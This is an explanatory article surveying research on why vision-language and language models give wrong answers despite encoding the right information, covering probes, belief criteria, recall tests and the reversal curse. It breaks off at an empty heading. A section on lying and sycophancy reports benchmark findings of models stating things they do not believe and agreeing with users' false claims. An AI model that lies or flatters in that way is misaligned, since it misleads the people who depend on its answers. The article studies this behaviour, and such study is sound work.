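# Telling apart what a model knows from what it says about images and facts

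## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, and a vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images. Both sometimes confidently state things that the image or the facts do not support, which researchers call hallucination. In some of these cases, the right answer can be found in the numbers the model computed while producing the wrong one, or the model gives it when the question is worded differently. A wrong answer may therefore come from missing information, or from information the model had and failed to report. Researchers have built several kinds of tests to distinguish these two causes.

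A user shows a VLM a photograph of a junction where the traffic light is red and asks what colour the light is. The VLM answers "green". In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) start from this error and ask whether the model never encoded the red, or encoded it but failed to use it.

### From the picture to the word

The picture goes first to the vision encoder, a neural network that cuts it into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image 896 pixels wide and high becomes 4,096 patches, and averaging over neighbours reduces these to 256 vectors. Each vector then represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A distant traffic light may take up only a small part of one such square, with sky filling much of the rest, so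 the red can be lost before any language processing begins. Even without averaging, the encoder may miss the colour of a small lamp.

The connector, usually a small network, then converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the kind the language model works with, called visual tokens. Sometimes only the connector needs training. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined ready-made vision encoders and language models by training the connector alone. The resulting VLMs wrote captions that averaged 6.0 out of 10 on an automatic quality score, compared with 8.5 for an off-the-shelf VLM.

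The connector can also lose detail. LLaVA, an openly available VLM that many researchers study, keeps all 576 of its patch vectors, while Qwen2.5-VL merges them in groups of four and keeps 144. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, then examined which patches it rebuilt poorly. In LLaVA, poor reconstruction of the patches that held the answer was associated with wrong answers to questions about photographs from blind and low-vision people. For example, when asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and some of the patches showing that number were among the ten rebuilt worst. They found no clear link in Qwen2.5-VL. They also concede that the rebuilding network may be at fault for a poor reconstruction, so the result suggests that the connector may lose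 the detail but doesn't establish it.

The visual tokens then enter the language model, followed by the tokens of the question (a text token is a word or part of one). The model passes every token through a long series of layers, and the vector it holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. At each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a plain neural network reworks each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). In most current VLMs the image comes before the question. Since information flows only forward, the visual tokens cannot adapt to the question, as Veikherman and colleagues point out, so if they encode the red at all, they do so whether or not the user asks about colour.

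The model predicts its next token from the last-layer hidden state of the last token alone, so any information that affects the answer has to reach that vector. The information that the lamp is red may stay in the visual token covering the lamp, or attention may copy the green of a shop sign instead. The red may also reach the vector but be outweighed by the language prior, which is the answer the model would give from text alone, such as "yellow" for a banana. The model then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "green" gets 48 percent and "red" 45, a reader who sees only the printed word can't tell that the two were nearly tied.

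### Encoded, recalled, used and said

Information counts as encoded when a study's test indicates that it is present in the model's weights or hidden states. These tests differ a great deal. Veikherman and colleagues use a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to read out one piece of information. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use only the model's outputs. They give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and ask it to complete the sentence or to answer a question at the end of the passage. They count the fact as encoded if the model gets either task right in more than half of its gradable attempts.

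A model recalls a fact when it retrieves the fact from its weights to answer a question. Calderon and colleagues use a strict test for recall, in which the model must succeed on four questions. These ask about the fact in both directions, such as from a band to the club where it first played and from the club to the band, with two wordings for each. Information is used if it affects the output, and said if it appears in the answer.

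The lamp example does not involve recall, because the lamp's colour is visible in the image. Identifying which company made the car in a picture requires both sight and a stored fact, and Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot cleanly classify errors on such questions.

A knowledge failure is a wrong answer that a model gives because it does not encode the needed information. A reporting failure is a wrong answer that it gives even though it encodes that information. A recall failure is a reporting failure in which the model has stored a fact but does not retrieve it for the question asked. The names vary between papers. Veikherman and colleagues use "visual-representation" and "visual-utilization" failures, while Calderon and colleagues use "encoding" and "recall" failures.

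The final answer alone cannot show whether a model lacks the right information or has it and fails to report it. Suppose two VLMs both answer "green" when asked the color of a red lamp. In one, averaging has blurred the lamp into the sky and left no trace of red. In the other, the visual token over the lamp strongly encodes red, but attention went to the shop sign. Any accuracy score marks both answers wrong. Veikherman and colleagues write φ = 1 when the model's representations hold enough to support the right answer and φ = 0 when they do not. They want to estimate P(φ = 1 | error), the share of errors that are reporting failures. Nobody can read φ directly from the output or the hidden states, so every estimate relies on an imperfect test.

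The estimate guides which fix to try. The VLM that lost the red needs a better encoder or finer patches, while the one that looked at the shop sign needs a better way of finding and using the information it already has. Calderon and colleagues make a similar distinction for facts: missing facts call for larger models or more training data, and inaccessible ones call for changes after pretraining.

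### Lying, sycophancy and doubt

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 different frameworks for it and applies the word to any error. This usage includes lies, which are a different thing.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made so that the listener will accept it as true. They give the model a reason to mislead about some fact, such as a request for disinformation, and record what it states. To find its belief, they ask about the same fact several times in a neutral way and check that the replies agree. They count a model that sincerely states a false belief as inaccurate, not as lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything,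 less honest (−0.60).

The traffic light example does not fit this scheme well. The user asked a neutral question. If the model answers "green" every time, then by Ren and colleagues' test it believes the light is green, so its answer is honest but inaccurate. A probe may still decode "red" from the visual tokens. The model can therefore have "known better" by the probe's standard but not by the behavioural one. Treating this kind of reporting failure as deceit would be a mistake.

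Sycophancy is a shift towards what the user seems to want. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines sycophantic agreement, in which a user makes a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, it analyses only cases where the model has shown that it knows the right answer under a neutral prompt. By that rule, the traffic light would be a case of sycophancy only if the model answered "red" to the plain question and switched after the user wrote that the light looked green. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider definition, which includes replies that are not false if the user's cue has displaced the model's own judgement. Sycophancy can also overlap with lying, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses the term "sycophantic lying" for a model that drops its original answer to match that of a user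 who claims expertise.

A model can also carry a signal that its answer is unreliable without carrying the right answer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from hidden states whether a model's reply to a question was correct. Such a probe might flag a wrong reply about the capital of Connecticut even if the hidden states didn't encode Hartford. With the traffic light, the hidden states might encode that the lamp is tiny and blurred, which is a good reason to distrust any colour word, but not that it is red. They can also encode red without any signal that the answer "green" is unreliable. A system can use a signal of unreliability to decline to answer, but it needs information about the right colour to correct the answer.

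Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Suppose a probe rates four answers for how likely they are to be correct. The two correct answers get 0.9 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives four comparisons:

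- 0.9 against 0.6: the correct answer scores higher
- 0.9 against 0.2: the correct answer scores higher
- 0.4 against 0.6: the wrong answer scores higher
- 0.4 against 0.2: the correct answer scores higher

Ranking three of the four pairs correctly gives an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It can also differ from the share of answers the probe classifies correctly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would accept the answers scored 0.9 and 0.6 and reject the other two, which is right in two cases out of four.

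On trivia questions put to the language model Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.60 from the average of the model's own output scores. A probe on the last token of the reply reached 0.71, and a probe on the tokens that spell out the answer reached 0.85, so the choice of token evidently matters a lot. All three numbers measure how well a method tells right replies from wrong ones. They do not show that the model knew the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

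### What a hidden state must do to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans track the truth on many matters. A model might do so too, though they treat this as an open question. They propose four standards that an internal state should meet before anyone treats it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

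Accuracy requires that the state be true on matters where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, and a state that is mostly wrong would not. For the traffic light, a readout of the visual tokens should give the right colour on most clear photographs of signals. But a probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason. The red lamp is at the top of an ordinary upright signal, so a probe could score well by detecting which lamp is lit, without detecting colour at all. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found the same problem with text, where probes that scored over 80 percent on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the data included sentences with "not".

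Coherence requires the states to be logically consistent. A readout that marks "the light is red" as true should mark "the light is not red" as false, mark a rewording as true, and mark "the light is red and the road is wet" as true only if it also marks "the road is wet" as true. Researchers can check some of this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent readout should mark exactly one of the two as true. A probe that classifies each colour separately could fail even a simple check by marking both red and green as true of the same lamp. Passing these checks does not prove much, however, since other properties of a sentence, such as whether most Westerners believe it, can be just as consistent as truth.

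Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. If detecting red takes one readout for a traffic light and another for a shirt, a researcher cannot trust either on a new object. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is pragmatic, meant to make the representation useful to the people studying it. They also see weak evidence that current models fail the strong version of the standard.

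Use requires that the model tend to draw on the state when it produces its output. A researcher can test this by changing the state and checking whether the output changes. In one of their toy examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If a researcher pushes the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. With the traffic light, the researcher would alter the visual tokens over the lamp until the readout went from red to green, then check whether the model's answers changed to match, including its answer to whether the car should stop.

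A reporting failure, in which the model represented the red but answered "green", need not break this last standard, because the standard concerns only what the state tends to do. If altering the lamp's tokens changes the answer in most photographs, the state functions as a belief about colour, and the error in this photograph is a lapse. If altering them never changes anything, the red is a by-product that only the researcher's classifier uses, and it is hard to see what "the model knew" would add.

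Saying that a classifier can read a fact from a model's activations is a much weaker claim than saying that the model knows it. A camera's image file of a red light contains the colour, and a classifier trained on the pixels will find it, but nobody would say that the file knows the light is red. A successful probe shows at most that the information reached the layer the probe reads. It may not show even that, because a positive result can rest on spurious cues, as Veikherman and colleagues warn.

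A failed readout doesn't reliably show that the information is absent, either. Krojer and colleagues compared ways of describing visual tokens in words across 15 VLMs, using another AI model to judge whether the words fitted the image. The logit lens, which passes a middle-layer hidden state through the model's output step to find the most likely words, gave a fitting description for 24 percent of visual tokens. Matching the tokens against hidden states from a large collection of captions gave a fitting description for 68 percent. A researcher using only the logit lens would have wrongly dismissed at least 44 of every 100 visual tokens as unreadable.

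Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Adding a chosen vector to hidden states to push the model's answers one way, known as steering, reliably changed behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity appeared when the probes were trained on diverse data. These results give some support to talk of belief in language models, but they do not settle whether a model believes something about a colour encoded in a visual token.

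Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think methods that map internal states onto beliefs are too fragile to give the results the field needs, and want interpretability to start from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein had examined internal states because they thought a model's behaviour gave too little evidence of its beliefs. For instance, a researcher cannot pay a model to bet honestly on what it believes. Their view of behavioural evidence seems too pessimistic for factual questions. A researcher can ask a model the same question in a hundred wordings without it remembering the earlier ones, and behaviour is almost the only evidence available for models whose weights are secret.

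## Asking for the same fact in different ways

A researcher can look for reporting failures without examining the model's internals, by asking for one fact in several ways and comparing the answers. Calderon and colleagues did this on a large scale for facts stored in a model's weights, partly because the strongest models' weights and training data are secret. They also doubt that existing methods for reading internal states reliably show whether a model encodes a fact.

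Calderon and colleagues score each fact instead of each question, and try to work out what state the fact is in. In their running example, the model has to name the well-known band that debuted at a club called the Boardwalk, which was Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may still name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played. An ordinary accuracy score would record one right answer and one wrong one.

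### From a Wikipedia paragraph to ten questions

The questions are based on facts that the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Each fact links two entities. A direct question asks for the entity that appears later in the article, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one.

One article says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the completion task, the model gets the article up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. In the contextual task, it gets the same text, but a question about the bassist's name replaces the unfinished sentence. The other questions come without the article. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, one in the article's own phrases and one in everyday language, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed.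 Each of these four also has a multiple-choice version with four options, which makes ten questions per fact.

Reverse questions often need an extra detail to have a single answer. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director. A filter using Google Search removed any fact with an ambiguous question. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, forming a collection called WikiProfile.

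They put all ten questions to 13 models, eight times each, with and without "thinking", meaning intermediate text that the model generates before its answer. That gave about 4.5 million responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them, and a second grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2 percent of a sample. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

This calculation excludes refusals and partly right answers. A question with three correct responses, one incorrect response and four that the grader could not classify scores 0.75.

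A model counts as encoding a fact if it scores above 0.5, with thinking off, on at least one of the two tasks that include the article's text. It counts as knowing the fact if it does so on all four closed-book questions, which include neither the article nor answer options.

### Five profiles of one fact

Combining the two tests gives five possible profiles. For the Oasis fact they would look like this:

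| Profile | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | It cannot name the Boardwalk even after reading the article up to that point, and it fails the closed-book test with or without thinking. |
| Recall failure | It names the Boardwalk when it has the article's text, but fails at least one of the four closed-book questions, even with thinking. |
| Direct recall | It names the Boardwalk when it has the text, and answers all four questions without thinking. |
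| Recall with thinking | It names the Boardwalk when it has the text, but answers all four questions only with thinking. |
| Inference without encoding | It cannot name the Boardwalk when it has the text, but answers all four questions with thinking. |

In the last case, the model may have worked out the answer. It might know that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and put the two together. This is also why Calderon and colleagues switch thinking off when they test encoding. But the model may have stored the fact all along without either encoding task bringing it out.

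### How much the models had stored

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
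| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of all facts despite having encoded them, and thinking reduced this to 11 or 12 percent. By this test, most of their remaining errors are recall failures. Recall failures also account for more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's remaining errors, even though it encoded fewer facts.

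The 95 to 98 percent applies to facts that Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose because models were likely to have stored them. The facts came from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and few facts are more widely covered. We can infer little from this figure about obscure facts in a court record or a local newspaper.

They also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving what it can access. In Google's Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. But a model can only have a recall failure on a fact it encodes, and the smaller model encoded few. Gemma3-1B directly recalled about 6 percent of the facts it encoded and Gemma3-27B about 47 percent, so by this measure the larger model was also much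 better at recall.

Facts from obscure pages were also stored well but recalled poorly. The researchers compared the fifth of pages with the fewest views to the fifth with the most. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Earlier work mostly attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity, but Calderon and colleagues think the strongest models have stored most of these facts and struggle to retrieve them.

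### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Calderon and colleagues deliberately required one success out of two on the encoding test and four out of four on the knowledge test. They argue that one successful completion is enough to show storage, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. But these thresholds make some gap between the two scores almost inevitable. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and each result were independent of the others. It would then "encode" 99 percent of facts and "know" 66 percent, close to the real results, even though recall was no harder for it than completion.

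This exaggerates the effect, because results on questions about the same fact are not independent. The direct questions give a better idea of its size, since they have the same answers as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, and all four questions for about 65 percent. Dropping the reverse questions would cut its recall gap roughly in half, from about 35 percent of encoded facts to 17 percent.

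The two standards alone can make rare and popular facts differ more on the knowledge test than on the encoding test, because the encoding test is lenient enough for both kinds to score near its ceiling, while the stricter knowledge test magnifies the difference. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a blog post about the study, accepts that the standards create a gap but puts more weight on its pattern. It wrongly argues that if the gap were an artefact, the difference between rare and popular facts would be about the same on both tests. If the imaginary model has a 93 percent chance of answering each question about a popular fact correctly and a 77 percent chance for a rare one, it passes the encoding test for 99.5 percent of popular facts and 95 percent of rare ones, much like Gemini-3-Pro, but passes the knowledge test for 75 and 35 percent.

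Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five thresholds other than 0.5, up to 0.99, at which a model must be right in every gradable response. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, recall failures still made up much of the error, and more than 10 percent of facts were still known only with thinking. This shows that the results don't depend on the threshold used for a single question, but it doesn't address the difference between "at least one" and "all four".

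The high threshold also makes lucky guesses less likely to count, because they should vary between responses. But a model can still meet it by making the same educated guess every time. The text before the missing word is typically about 100 words long, and it may help the model narrow down the answer as well as recall it. The researchers tried to filter out answers that could be guessed. For example, under their instructions, a sentence placing the airline Airlink in "Johannesburg, South Africa" should be rejected, since anyone could supply the country. But a language model applies these filters, and one set of instructions includes as a suitable example a country singer whose singles charted on "Hot Country Songs", which someone who had never heard of the singer could guess. That set is used only to check whether the answer is unique, and a separate filter is used to check difficulty.

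Gemma3-1B encoded 14 percent of the facts, which suggests that a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the text. A strong model can guess better. One could measure how often models guess correctly by giving them articles about events after their training ended, where any success would have to come from guessing.

Wording seems to matter less than one might expect. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons between article-like and everyday phrasing. But these tests compare overall success rates, so a model could still fail on one wording of the Oasis question and pass on the other if the reverse happened with other facts.

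### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities so that the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the trained model had to supply the name from the description, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

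Most readers took this to mean that the model had stored a link from Barrington to the film but not the reverse. Calderon and colleagues found the same asymmetry in real facts. Twelve of the 13 models they tested recalled fewer encoded facts when the question was reversed, with GPT-5 falling from 82.9 to 74 percent. The pattern held when they included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

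The result changed when models chose from four options that included the right answer. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models would have struggled in this format too if they lacked the reverse link, and therefore call the reversal curse "a recall problem".

The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, and match it to the question, without having to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Recognising the answer shows that the fact is in the weights, but not that the model holds a link in both directions. The options may also make some reverse questions too easy. In the Love and Money example, one of the wrong answers to the reverse question is Friends Again, a band that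 the question rules out.

Studies that control the training data suggest that models store the two directions of a fact separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model trained only on forward facts, the correct reverse answer scores no higher than the wrong ones. The part of the weight matrix that would hold the reverse link stays at zero. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models understood what an inverse relation means but still failed to reverse facts because of the order in which they had learned them. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that overcome the reversal curse. These worked only when training made the model predict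 the entity that normally comes first, and the hidden states looked more like two separate entries than one shared fact.

So whether the reversal curse is a recall failure depends partly on what counts as the fact. The information that links Oasis to the Boardwalk is in the weights, and the model can produce it when asked another question, which fits the definition of a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues make the stronger claim that models are "aware of the bidirectional association", which the multiple-choice results don't establish. Also, unlike invented facts, real ones are often stated in both orders on the web, so a large model may well have learned many of them in both orders.

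### What thinking recovers

For models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know. This is probably the study's best evidence for recall failures. The model answers the same four questions under the same threshold with and without thinking, so the gain cannot come from the difference between "at least one" and "all four", and the model receives no new information.

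Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between its scores on the two types from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make the responses more varied, so that a model that gave the same wrong club eight times now gives the right one twice. It may let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it may help the model retrieve a stored answer.

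More variety could raise the chance of at least one correct response, but it should not make a model correct nearly every time. The researchers therefore estimated how many questions each model would get right in at least a given share of its eight responses. In models trained to think, the number of such questions rose even when the required share was high, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. Three of the Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. GPT-4.1, prompted the same way, improved slightly.

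It is harder to separate inference from retrieval. Thinking recovered under 20 percent of the facts that models had not encoded, a far smaller share than for encoded facts, and the questions need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues take this as support for retrieval, though they accept that some of the difference would also be expected if models were inferring the answers. A model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Another problem with the comparison is that an encoded fact counts as unknown if the model misses just one of the four questions. Many of these facts were therefore close to passing, and any general improvement would be enough for them to pass.

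In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested more directly why thinking helps. Two of them also worked on WikiProfile. The team replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another set. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The extra tokens evidently give the model room for useful computation even when they contain no reasoning, though the benefit faded beyond about 2,000 tokens and never matched that of real reasoning.

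Much of the remaining gain comes from the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in the chance that at least one of several sampled answers was right. Recalling that Oasis came from Manchester might make the Boardwalk easier to recall in the same way. The reasoning also tended to list candidate answers, which may be why thinking helps so much with reverse questions. Once the model has written "Oasis", it can check the link in the direction it learned.

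The same process can also cause wrong answers, because the model may invent the facts it uses as reminders. Gekhman and colleagues checked these intermediate facts with a search-enabled model and found that reasoning with false ones was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues note that thinking can also make a model fail on some facts it knows without thinking.

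Asking a model to reason more brings only small gains. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 1.1 points on one set of trivia questions and 1.3 on another. The same cue did not help on mathematics, where the models already reasoned well, which suggests that their training had not taught them to reason as effectively when recalling facts. Thinking also takes more computation. In the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested, 10 to 20 percent of facts were accessible only through thinking, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell in advance which questions need it.

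## Recognising a thing in a picture and recalling facts about it

When a question names its subject, as the questions about Oasis did, the model only has to recall a fact. But if a user shows a VLM a picture of Tom Cruise and asks, "Where was this actor born?", the model has to recognise Cruise and then recall his birthplace, and it can fail at either step.

Asking "Where was Tom Cruise born?" tests recall without recognition. If the model gets this right but the picture question wrong, it has stored the fact. If it can also say that the picture shows Tom Cruise, it can do each step separately but fails to combine them, which is a recall failure.

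### The cost of replacing a name with a picture

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of question in seven VLMs, including GPT-4V. Their pictures showed everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. Most questions required general knowledge about the thing shown, but the digit questions required arithmetic, such as adding 17 to the digit in the image.

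The researchers kept a question only if the model identified the thing in the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and failed when given no name and an uninformative image, such as random pixels. The last check removed questions the model could guess. On average, 792 questions remained for each combination of model and dataset. The models answered 84.7 percent correctly when given the name and an uninformative image, but only 42.1 percent when given the real picture and no name.

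The halving probably overstates the problem. The model had already answered every remaining question correctly with the name in the prompt, so it was likely to score well when the name appeared again. Removing guessable questions also widens the gap, because it mainly lowers the score for pictures.

The gap was widest for digits, at 98.7 percent against 31.3, even though adding 17 to 5 requires no stored fact about the thing shown. The difficulty seems to extend beyond factual recall. Alonso, Azkune and colleagues found something similar in *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities* (2025), where all the information was in the prompt. They showed models a scene of coloured shapes with a written list of the objects' names and properties other than colour, and asked questions such as what the red object was called. People got 97.9 percent right over the whole test,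 and the best model, Claude 3.5, got 83.3 percent.

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, filtered their questions less heavily. They built PopVQA, which contains 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, each with at least two factual questions. One question asks who Robin Williams's spouse is, referring to him either by name or as "the subject of this image". They first asked each model to name the subject of every picture, then tested it only on the subjects it had named correctly.

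| Model | Subjects named correctly | Accuracy with picture (%) | Accuracy with name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 21.6 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 20.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3 | 47.6 |

Here the gap ranges from 4 to 18 points. When asked for the spouse, parent, sibling or child of the person in the picture, the models often gave that person's own name. In those cases they had recognised the person but failed to recall the relative.

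A picture can also help a model guess the answer without recognising the subject. For example, an athlete in a French national kit probably speaks French. Qwen2-VL did better on paintings when given the picture (44.5 percent) than when given the title (27.6 percent), apparently because it could make better guesses from what was visible. The overall gap is therefore the net effect of pictures making some questions harder and others easier.

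Both studies excluded the pictures that a model failed to recognise, and in PopVQA these were the great majority. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 6 percent of the subjects and Qwen2-VL named 20 percent. The gap in recall is real, but with pictures like these, a user would more often see a model fail to recognise the subject.

Newer models still have both problems. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about cultural concepts fell by about 8 to 28 points when a picture replaced the name, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. Recognition scores were well below scores on text, so much of that drop may come from failing to recognise what is in the picture. Larger models did not fix this. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters added about 29 points on descriptions in text but only 11 on recognition.

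### Recognition in the middle layers

One proposed explanation for the gap starts from how language models recall facts from text. When a model processes the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the feedforward networks in its early layers add information about the glacier, including that it is in Argentina, to the hidden states at the tokens of its name. In later layers, attention moves the relevant information to the last token.

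In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue that many VLMs recognise the glacier in a photograph only in their middle layers. Hidden states pass through the layers in one direction, so by then they are past the early layers that would have retrieved its location, Argentina. The model can therefore identify the glacier but fail to recall facts about it.

Researchers compared how well 14 VLMs answered questions about the subjects of Wikipedia images when given either the picture or the subject's name. They discarded a question if the model couldn't first identify the subject from the picture. On 1,000 remaining questions per model, 11 of the 14 did worse with the picture than with the name. The largest drops were in the LLaVA models, which add a vision encoder to an existing language model with fairly little further training. Gemma 3, which was trained on images and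 text together from the start, had no drop. Some of the other drops were small enough to be chance, such as the 2-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

To find where recall happens, they added noise to the name or the image and estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the resulting change in the output. When the input was a name, two places mattered in every model: the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the last token. When the input was a picture, only the later place mattered in the three LLaVA models they examined, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

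They also trained probes at every layer to identify which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well from the start.

These probes read the hidden states over the question, not the visual tokens. A poor result in an early layer therefore shows that the subject's identity hasn't yet reached the question, though the visual tokens may already encode it. Cohen and colleagues' experiments suggest this sometimes happens. They used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. For example, partway through the network, they replaced the visual tokens from a picture of LeBron James with those from the Spotify logo. LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the second picture when the swap was at or before layer 14, and switched to naming the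 first when the swap was around layer 20 of 32. Most of the information about identity evidently left the visual tokens between those layers.

In another test, Cohen and colleagues stopped the language model from updating the visual tokens until layer 20. LLaVA-MORE with the SigLIP encoder could still name almost half of the subjects it had recognised before, so the visual tokens entering the language model already contained enough information to identify those subjects.

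The gap was slightly larger for subjects that the model could identify early, though it should have been smaller if late recognition were the cause. For LLaVA-MORE with the CLIP encoder, accuracy fell by 18.2 points on subjects identifiable from the first five layers and by 15.4 points on the rest. With SigLIP, the figures were 18.3 and 17.0. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the delay is in the transfer instead, so that the identity is present early but reaches the question too late to be of use. According to *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), other researchers have found that VLMs use separate internal pathways to recall facts from names and from pictures, which could produce a gap even without a delay.

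Ashok and colleagues saw a similar pattern in timing when they used the logit lens to follow the chosen answer through the layers of a LLaVA model. Correct answers began to gain probability earlier than wrong ones, and an answer that gained most of its probability after layer 25 was often wrong. A model might also settle on an answer later when the question is harder, so this doesn't establish that the delay causes the error.

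### Supplying the missing step

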